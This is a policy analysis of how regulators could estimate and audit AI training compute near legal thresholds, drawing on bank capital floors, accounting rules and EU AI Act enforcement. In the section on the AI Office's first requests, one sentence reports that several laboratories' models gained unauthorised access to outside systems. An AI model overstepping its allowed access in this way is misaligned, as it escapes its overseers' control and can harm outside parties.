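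When Epoch AI tried several counting tools in 2022, none met its needs, and most gave wrong results once the backward pass was included. A regulator would therefore have to approve particular tools, or at least ask developers to test their tools on a small run whose operations they can count by hand.

Electricity meter readings are independent of the architecture too, but they help check only some of the formula's inputs. By Epoch AI's figures for a common server and an efficient data centre, each chip accounts for up to 1.38 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Model X's 7.2 million chip-hours would therefore use up to 9.9 million kilowatt-hours. A reading close to that supports the developer's figures for chips and time but provides little evidence about utilisation, because chips waiting for data can look busy while completing few operations.

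### Why the highest estimate is too high on average

Taking the highest of several honest estimates gives a figure that is too high on average, because it selects the method that erred upwards most. This bias grows with the size of the errors.

Suppose that two estimates have independent errors, that the logarithm of each error is normally distributed around zero, and that its standard deviation is σ. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average error is zero, so only half the gap remains. The gap between two such errors has a standard deviation of σ√2, and the average size of a normally distributed quantity is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected error of the higher estimate is therefore

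½ × σ√2 × √(2/π) = σ/√π

If σ is 0.2, about two-thirds of estimates are within roughly 20% of the true value. With two methods, the highest estimate has an expected error of 0.113 on the logarithmic scale, so it overstates compute by about 12%. With three methods, the expected error is 3σ/(2√π), or 0.169, and the overstatement is about 18%.

Errors of this size would put two estimates about 1.25 times apart on average, close to the gaps for Models X and Y. The higher of two estimates exceeds their geometric mean by the square root of the ratio between them, so if the usual ratio is 1.4, as in Epoch AI's comparison, reporting the higher estimate gives an upward bias of about 18% even with only two methods.

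The bias shrinks as the methods' errors become more correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, reporting the higher of two estimates overstates compute by about 8% on average. With a correlation of 1 there is no bias, but the second method adds no protection. A regulator using this rule therefore can't get both an unbiased figure and independent checks.

The table shows how often each rule would misclassify two models near the threshold if σ is 0.2 and the errors are independent. One model actually used 0.90 × 10^25 FLOP and the other used 1.10 × 10^25 FLOP.

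| Reported figure | Model at 0.90 wrongly above | Model at 1.10 wrongly below |
|---|---|---|
| One method, fixed in advance | 30% | 32% |
| Lowest of two | 9% | 53% |
| Geometric mean of two | 23% | 25% |
| Highest of two | 51% | 10% |
| Highest of three | 66% | 3% |

If developers may choose their method after seeing the results, their reports will tend to resemble the second row, where more than half the models at 1.10 are missed. The highest-estimate rule has the opposite problem of wrongly including models. Compared with the geometric mean, it raises the false-alarm rate by 28 percentage points and lowers the rate of missed models by 15 points. If equally many models are on each side of the threshold, this is worthwhile only when missing a model is nearly twice as bad as wrongly including one.

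A regulator could remove the average bias by dividing the higher of two estimates by 1.12. Model X's figure would drop to 1.04 and Model Y's to 1.03. But the right divisor depends on σ, which nobody knows well, and the division would also lower the figures of developers whose measurements are precise.

### Models caught by mistake

Without such a correction, the rule effectively lowers the threshold from 1.00 to about 0.89 × 10^25 FLOP, a small shift compared with the range of model sizes. If 100 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, about five would cross the lowered threshold. The burden could grow, since Epoch AI projects that the number of models above compute thresholds will rise faster each year and reach tens to hundreds by 2030.

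Some researchers think this kind of precision hardly matters. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, a 2024 paper, argued that exact estimation details are not critical while the compute for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 12% bias equals one month of growth. Erben and colleagues point out that compute thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart, so even doubling a figure of 2 × 10^25 would make little difference.

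Both arguments are right about the largest models, which are far above any current European threshold, and they make the bias easier to accept. But they don't help the developer of Model Y, which would take on extra duties because the reported estimate counts operations its chips never performed.

The law may not allow the shift either. Guidelines cannot change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, whether to 0.89 × 10^25 or to 1.30 × 10^25. Without new legislation, the Commission could use the highest estimate as a reason to ask questions, but probably not as conclusive proof that a model exceeds the threshold.

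A better design would therefore make the highest estimate the default and let the developer rebut it. The developer of Model Y could show which parameters were frozen, correct the formula and report 0.92 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer of Model X would have to explain why 0.27 × 10^25 FLOP should not count, and under the European guidelines it has no good reason to exclude them while its synthetic data are private. It makes sense to require the developer to explain the gap between the estimates because it knows how it trained the model.

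This version also gives some developers a reason to measure compute more accurately. If a model's true training compute is 0.95 times the threshold, its developer has a reason to improve any estimate that is too high. But a developer whose model used 1.05 times the threshold, and whose two estimates are both just under it, still has a reason not to improve them.

### Errors that every method shares

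Taking the highest of several estimates does not help when all of them are too low. If Model X's developer ran work on an undisclosed second cluster, both estimates would omit it, and so would any third estimate based on the same records.

The rules can also introduce the same error into both estimates. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave operations out of their detailed tracking if those operations together make up less than 20% of training compute, unless the authority asks for them. They chose this limit because it is slightly above the error that remains after averaging. Suppose a model used 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP, just under a fifth of it on many small operations. If its developer leaves these out of the formula and also subtracts them from the hardware logs, both estimates come to 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues rely on the hardware-based estimate to reveal such omissions,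 so a regulator that allows the exemption should require developers to keep these operations in that estimate.

### What belongs on the list

Under a rule to report the highest estimate from a list of methods, adding a method can raise the reported figure but never lower it. Regulators will therefore be tempted to add methods and developers to argue for removing them, so they will dispute which methods belong on the list instead of which formula is right.

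Because developers report the highest estimate, a correct formula has to replace one that overstates compute, not just join it on the list. Model Y's estimate is 1.15 with 6PD and 0.92 with either the formula for frozen parameters or the hardware method, so its developer still reports 1.15. For a mixture-of-experts model, a formula that used total parameters could overstate compute eightfold, and no other estimate could lower the reported figure.

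Estimates from test scores should stay off the list. Epoch AI uses them for models whose developers publish little. It fits a curve to the scores and compute of known models, then uses the curve to estimate a new model's compute from its scores. This method is useful because it needs no information from the developer. But if a company found a way to train a better model with less compute, the method would overestimate the compute it used, and the highest-estimate rule would impose a legal burden on the company for being efficient.

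The regulator also has to apply the rule to the total, not to each stage of training. Suppose a model has two stages, with estimates in units of 10^25 FLOP:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture-based | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Hardware-based | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Higher of the two | 0.60 | 0.45 | **1.05** |

Each method's total for the model is below the threshold, but adding the higher estimate for each stage gives a total above it. More stages would increase this upward bias.

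It is therefore best to list only two estimates, one based on architecture, using the most accurate formula for the design, and one based on hardware, using approved counters. Both should follow the legal definition of what counts. With these corrections, both estimates are 1.17 for X and 0.92 for Y, while those for Z are 0.95 and 0.97, and the rule classifies all three correctly. Which estimate is higher would then rarely matter, and the rule would mainly be useful when a developer leaves work out of one calculation but forgets or is unable to leave it out of the other.

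### The floor under banks' own models

Bank regulators have faced a similar problem. A bank must have enough capital to absorb losses, and riskier loans require more. Under the international Basel III standards, the regulator either prescribes a risk weight for each kind of loan or lets a bank calculate weights with its own models. A €100 million loan with a 50% weight counts as €50 million of risk, so a bank whose model gives a weight of 25% needs half as much capital for it.

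Banks' models can produce different risk estimates for the same loans. In 2013, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the standards, compared how 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. It found that differences in their practices could move the capital ratios of some outlying banks by up to 2 percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%.

The Committee's answer was the output floor, which stops a bank's own models from reducing its requirement below 72.5% of the result from the prescribed weights. In the terms used here, it is a highest-estimate rule with a discount on one of the estimates:

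Reported risk = max(own models, 0.725 × prescribed method)

If a bank's total risk is €50 billion according to its own models and €100 billion under the prescribed weights, the bank must use €72.5 billion. This floor applies to the bank's total, so a low figure for one group of loans can offset a high one elsewhere. The think tank CEPS (2026) says the floor limits how far the models can diverge from the prescribed method but does not prohibit them.

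The same discount would be too generous for training compute. If the developer of Model X chose 6PD and the regulator prescribed the hardware-based method, the floor would be 72.5% of 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, or 0.85 × 10^25. The developer's own figure of 0.90 × 10^25 is higher, so the developer would report that. A developer with a low enough estimate could stay under the threshold with a model of up to 1.38 × 10^25 FLOP, even more than the European 30% margin permits. The floor would have to be at least 86% to put Model X over the threshold. A floor works better for banks because capital requirements rise gradually with risk, whereas a model is either over a compute threshold or not.

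But a discount does reduce false alarms. If the regulator prescribed 6PD, a floor of 86% would give 0.99 for Model Y, and its developer could use its own figure to report a total just under the threshold. Whether a discount is right depends on how well the prescribed method fits the model, and choosing the list raises the same problem.

Countries have treated the floor differently. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* reports that most of the framework has been in force in the European Union since 2025. The floor will not fully apply there until 2032, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Britain published its final rules in January 2026. According to KPMG, they start on 1 January 2027, and the floor reaches its full level on 1 January 2030. The United States proposed in March 2026 to have no general floor. CEPS explains that the proposal also removes most of the banks' own models for credit risk,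 and a country that prescribes the method has little need for a floor.

The transitions are long because the floor changes the result for many banks. According to Basel Committee figures in *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, the floor would bind 6% of banks at the end of 2021 and almost a quarter by 2028. A compute regulator could similarly ask developers to calculate several estimates for a year before the highest one has legal effect. The regulator would then know how many models the rule would add, and would have far better evidence on the gap between methods than 23 pairs provide.

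### Prudence and neutrality

Accountants have argued for decades about whether figures should be deliberately biased in one direction. Under the traditional idea of prudence, companies recorded likely losses early and gains late so that investors would not be too optimistic. The IASB removed prudence from its Conceptual Framework in 2010 because deliberate bias conflicts with neutrality. It brought the word back in 2018, defined more narrowly as caution when making judgements under uncertainty. Prudence in this sense does not allow a company to understate or overstate its assets.

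The objection to deliberately understating profit is that it misinforms investors twice. A company that overstates its bad debts reports too little profit this year and too much later, when customers pay after all. An investor who sells at too low a price in the first year loses, just as one who buys at an inflated price does.

The highest-estimate rule would fail this test of neutrality. It would also mislead anyone studying trends, because the bias depends on how many estimates a developer has and how precise they are. A developer with two precise measurements would report almost the true figure, while one with three rough ones might report a figure 18% too high. Compute could therefore appear to grow only because developers made more estimates.

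The reply is that a trigger for scrutiny has a different purpose from a measurement for investors. Investors don't trade on Model Y's compute figure, and a regulator who finds that the model used only 0.92 × 10^25 FLOP can drop the matter. A model that avoids scrutiny because of a low estimate may never be checked again. Erben and colleagues accept a deliberate overestimate on similar grounds. When programs using different number formats share a chip and nobody can separate their work, they recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, which gives the highest result, because this suits a rule meant to address risk.

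The strength of this reply depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. If the developer only has to notify the regulator and explain why its estimates differ, a false alarm takes a few days' work and the bias is easy to justify. If crossing the threshold immediately imposes all the duties, the highest estimate determines the model's legal classification, and the case for neutrality is much stronger. In that case, the regulator should classify the model by the best-supported estimate and treat the highest one as a reason to look more closely.

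## Who checks the method and the figures

Checking a compute estimate closely requires someone who can see the developer's records and knows how to examine them. Listed companies in the United States have an auditor to do this for their financial accounts, and a securities regulator oversees the process. AI developers have no equivalent auditor, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on them only since August 2026.

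### The auditor's report on consistency

Auditors of American listed companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB's *AS 2820* (2008) requires an auditor to judge whether a change of accounting principle, or the correction of an old misstatement, has materially affected how well a company's figures compare from year to year. If it has, the auditor adds a paragraph to the audit report identifying the change and referring readers to the company's note about it.

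When a company changes an accounting principle, the auditor also checks that the new principle is accepted and that the company has accounted properly for the effect of the change, disclosed enough about it, and justified the new principle as preferable. If the change fails any of these tests and its effect is material, the auditor must issue a qualified or an adverse opinion. A qualified opinion means the accounts are fair except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means they are not fair.

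The auditor has to compare the new accounts with both the earlier figures as they now appear and the accounts the company originally published, so the company cannot hide a change by recalculating earlier figures. A new auditor must also look back at the year before it took over, so replacing the auditor does not hide the change either.

An auditor's report needs no such paragraph for an ordinary change of estimate, such as a longer expected life for a machine, but it does need one when the change comes from a new method. A compute rule could copy this distinction. An outside assessor would have to report a change if the developer of Model X moved from 6PD to hardware logs, but not if the developer only replaced a forecast with a final figure.

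For larger companies, auditors also examine the systems that produce the figures. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* lists a restatement that corrects a material misstatement among the signs of a "material weakness" in those systems. An auditor who finds such a weakness normally has to give an adverse opinion on the systems. If the company restricts what the auditor can examine, the auditor gives no opinion. The same approach would suit compute, because a faulty token log or chip counter probably affects the figures for more than one model.

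### Letters about preferable methods

According to the law review article *Instruction H(f) and Preferability* (1977), the SEC introduced preferability letters because it wanted companies to change accounting methods only when this improved their reporting. In such a letter, an auditor agrees that a client's new method is preferable. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen petitioned against the requirement. Andersen (1976) objected that neither the profession nor the SEC had set criteria for deciding which permitted method was preferable, so each auditor had to make a subjective choice.

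The objection is at least as strong for compute, since specialists disagree about whether architecture-based or hardware-based estimates are better, and an assessor could honestly sign a letter in favour of either. The regulator would first have to define "preferable", for example as closer to the number of operations that the law counts. An assessor could then approve a change from 6PD to a formula that allows for Model Y's frozen parameters, and refuse a change from hardware logs to 6PD for Model X.

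The SEC's staff have objected to letters when a company and its auditor could not show that the new method was preferable, according to staff guidance in PwC's *4230.1 Going Concern Modifications [AS 2415]*. Common industry practice may not be enough to show this. However, the staff do not require a letter for a change of estimate that results from a new method, which is the category closest to most changes in compute estimates.

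### Whether these checks change behaviour

There is little direct evidence. Keune, Keune and Quick (2017), in *Voluntary Changes in Accounting Principle*, collected auditors' letters from 1995 to 2013 and analysed changes at 1,006 companies. The number of changes rose from 51 a year to 61 after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, then fell back to 51 once companies had to apply new principles to past years. The share of changes with a disclosed effect on profit fell from 79% before the Act to 40% in the last period. Keune and colleagues suggest that having to recalculate past figures made such changes more burdensome for managers.

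Companies were filing more letters about routine matters, which explains part of the fall. Nearly 44% of the letters from 2010 to 2014 concerned the date on which companies test whether acquired businesses have lost value, according to Audit Analytics' *Trends in Preferability Letters*. The SEC eventually advised companies to file letters about changes to this date only if they were material, according to Audit Analytics' *Preferability Letters*. A compute regulator that asked for a letter about every small change could also expect many routine letters.

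The letters also show only the changes that auditors accepted, so nobody can count the changes that auditors talked companies out of, which would be the best evidence that the check works. Keune and colleagues review earlier studies which found that companies close to breaching their loan terms were more likely to make changes that raised profit, so the auditor's involvement did not remove the temptation. The review includes only two studies of auditors' own influence, both descriptive and from the 1970s. One found that clients of one audit firm reported fewer changes than other firms' clients, and the other found no link between the choice of auditor and whether a change raised or lowered profit.

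The best evidence for auditing is still that, after 2002, the gap just below zero profit disappeared from fully audited annual accounts but not from quarterly ones. A full examination of the figures is therefore probably more effective than a letter about the method.

### What the European Commission can do

The Commission's AI Office now has a complete set of enforcement powers over general-purpose models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists them by article of the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Article 101). It can also require a provider to take a model off the market.

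Evaluations measure what a model can do, so they can't establish how many operations went into training it, but they can raise suspicion about a reported figure. Erben and colleagues suggest using them for spot checks on models that developers place clearly below the threshold. If a model reported at 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP performs like models that took ten times as much compute, the regulator has reason to ask questions, although a more efficient training method could also explain the result.

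The power to request information is more useful. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request is punishable in itself. Answering with half-truths is also punishable, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

A developer that believes its model is below the threshold does not have to notify anyone, so the developer of Model X can settle on 0.90 × 10^25 FLOP and never make a statement to the Commission. But if the Commission formally asks for every estimate the developer has made, and the developer sends 0.90 and leaves out its other result, 1.17, the answer is incomplete. The Commission could then fine the developer without first deciding whether the 30% margin allows developers to report the lower figure.

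### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described them in an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

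Public accounts of the requests do not mention training compute. It may have come up indirectly, since Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, infers that the AI Office expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk. But compute does not seem to have been a priority after a summer in which several laboratories' models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

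The Commission could add a standard question about compute to its next round of requests without making them much longer. It could ask developers for both estimates, with their inputs, for every model above 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and for the date they first calculated each estimate.

### American state laws

California's law allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. The law penalises large developers for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It does not require developers to report a compute figure, so a developer that wrongly estimates its model's training compute at below 10^26 FLOP may tell the state nothing. The attorney general would then have to discover the model before seeking a penalty. New York's penalties are similar for a first violation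 and rise to $3 million for later ones.

Neither law requires an independent audit of training compute. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) mentions annual third-party audits among the controls in American state legislation, and describes an Illinois act that covers both the development and release of models. But an auditor who examines a company's safety procedures may not recalculate its FLOP count.

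### Comparing the two estimates

The easiest check is to compare a developer's architecture-based and hardware-based estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but they consider a twofold difference innocent. For differences in between, the regulator can ask for the inputs and a justification of each estimate.

The tenfold test detects only gross misreporting. A developer could pass it with estimates of 0.9 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, although the higher figure is five times the European threshold. Near a threshold, whether the two estimates fall on opposite sides matters more than how far apart they are. It would be better to flag any pair that falls on opposite sides, including Model X's estimates, which differ by only 30%.

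Agreement between the estimates is weak evidence that they are correct, since both can use invented inputs or omit the same work. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing figures from the same provider cannot detect fraud, and that an independent party would need access to the hardware.

### Cloud providers' records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which, for billing, record the number and type of chips, the hours of use and the network connections. A regulator can use these records, which the developer does not control, to check three of the four inputs to the hardware formula, but not utilisation.

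For Model X, the billing records are consistent with a reported figure of either 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP at 45% utilisation or 0.90 × 10^25 FLOP at about 35%. Both are plausible, so the billing records are not enough to determine which figure is right.

Checking the estimates against a bill is a much better way to catch a false account of the run than checking them against each other. If the developer of the unfrozen version of Model Y copied Model Y's honest disclosure, the developer's two estimates would agree with each other but not with its bill.

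| | What the developer claims | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 26 days | 33 days |
| Chip-hours | 6.2 million | 8.0 million |
| Utilisation | 41% | 40% |
| Electricity, at up to 1.38 kW per chip | 8.6 million kWh | 11.0 million kWh |
| Training compute | 0.92 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP |

The cloud company also needs to know which jobs were training. Using tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks is a strong sign. Software can look for subtler signs, such as patterns in power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a test in which such software identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But if 50 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it will flag about 48 training runs and about 48 other jobs, so about half its flags will be wrong. Nobody has systematically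 tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

A developer can also divide its training between several cloud companies, none of which sees the total. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments to demand their records. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which developers ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them as proof. A developer could promise to do this in its method statement. Refusing would not break any rule, but the regulator would then know to check that developer first.

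### Electricity

Energy use gives a rough check on chip-hours. If a meter shows that the unfrozen run used 11 million kilowatt-hours, a claim of 26 days cannot be right, because 10,000 chips could have used only about 8.6 million in that time. A reading of 8 million would be much weaker evidence, since it could come from a short run at full power or a longer one at lower power.

The AI Act already requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but a developer that falsifies its chip-hours can calculate a matching energy figure. The regulator therefore needs readings from the electricity company's meter. That meter usually covers a whole building, where other customers may be running weather simulations or using trained models to answer users' questions. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no published study has measured how often someone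 relying on power readings alone would mistake other work for training.

### Training runs that nobody declares

All these checks start from a reported figure. To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering, and that regulators keep a map of large clusters. The revoked American executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s. Model X's cluster has a peak of 10^19 FLOP/s, a tenth of that limit, yet the training run passed the European threshold in 26 days. A European register would need a much lower limit and would cover many more clusters.

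Employees may be a better source. The AI Office has a confidential tool for whistleblowers, and European law protects them from retaliation. A method statement would help employees recognise a violation. An engineer may not know whether European law counts synthetic data, but can see that the company promised to count it and did not.

### Developers that own their data centres

When a developer owns its chips, a regulator has no outside company's bills to compare with the developer's report. The same is true if the developer and the cloud company belong to one group. The developer then controls the logs, the utilisation figures and sometimes the electricity meter inside the building.

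Some outside evidence remains. Chip makers have invoices, electricity companies have bills, and a listed company's financial auditor already examines what it spends on chips and electricity. An inspector could compare the number of chips in the developer's report with the number in its accounts. But these records cover the whole company, so if it owns 200,000 chips, they cannot show whether 10,000 or 13,000 of them were used for Model X.

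Counting operations on the chip itself would be more precise. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that could do this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the chips' owner may be able to tamper with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, a regulator that distrusts a developer has to interview its staff and inspect its original logs.

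### What a consistency rule helps to prove

A reported figure can be too low because the developer chose a favourable method, made a careless mistake or lied. A regulator needs different evidence in each case, and a method statement provides some of it.

| Reported figure | Example | What the method statement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Defensible but favourable | Model X at 0.90 × 10^25 FLOP, using 6PD | Proof of a breach if the developer had declared another method |
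| Careless error | A token count that leaves out repeated passes over the data | Proof that the developer did not use the source it had declared |
| False statement | A claim that most parameters were frozen | A precise claim to test, but no evidence that it is false |

The rule helps most with choices that favour the developer. If the developer of Model X had declared the hardware-based method and then reported a 6PD figure, the regulator could prove the breach from the declaration and the report alone, without establishing the true compute or anyone's intentions. If the developer had declared 6PD from the start, there would be no breach, and only a rule about the method itself could help.

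Negligence is hard to show when an error is careless. Suppose a developer states that its token count comes from the training log, but enters the size of its dataset instead and so misses 163 of 164 passes. It has ignored its own procedure and can hardly claim to have been careful.

A lie is harder to prove because a false figure may be fully consistent with the declared method. The regulator needs a bill, a meter reading, an original log or a witness to show that the figure is false. The method statement can still help to show intent once the facts are known, since a developer that wrote down how to measure utilisation cannot easily say that it misunderstood the question.

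A consistency rule would also need its own penalty, because current European fines apply only to breaches of the Act and to false or missing answers to the Commission.

### Who could do the auditing

Accounting firms know how to trace a figure to an independent document, but few of their staff could tell whether a chip counter handles different number formats correctly. Engineers have the opposite strengths, and the best ones often work for the developers. A mixed team seems most practical. The regulator would also need some engineers to judge the auditors' work. Erben and colleagues recommend that the regulator build lasting expertise in-house instead of convening a committee from time to time.

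The cost of an audit should be manageable. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP of training costs about $7 million, which would put Model X at roughly $8 million. An audit by three specialists, each working 20 days at $2,000 a day, would cost $120,000, or about 1.5% of the training cost. The percentage would be lower for larger models, and few of those would need an audit unless they were close to an American threshold.

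Auditor independence is a harder problem. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors, but a large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. With only tens of models near the European threshold, a specialist compute auditor might depend on three or four developers for most of its income. Cloud companies are not independent either, since they earn money from the developers they would be checking and some train competing models.

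The regulator could choose the auditor and have the developer pay for the audit. The auditor would then have less reason to please the developer. The regulator could also assign the same team to several companies, which would help the team notice when one developer's utilisation or list of omissions looked unusual. The developer would have to trust that team with its trade secrets, so the team's staff should not be free to move straight to one of the developer's competitors. This restriction will make it harder to recruit engineers, and the regulator may have to pay them more.
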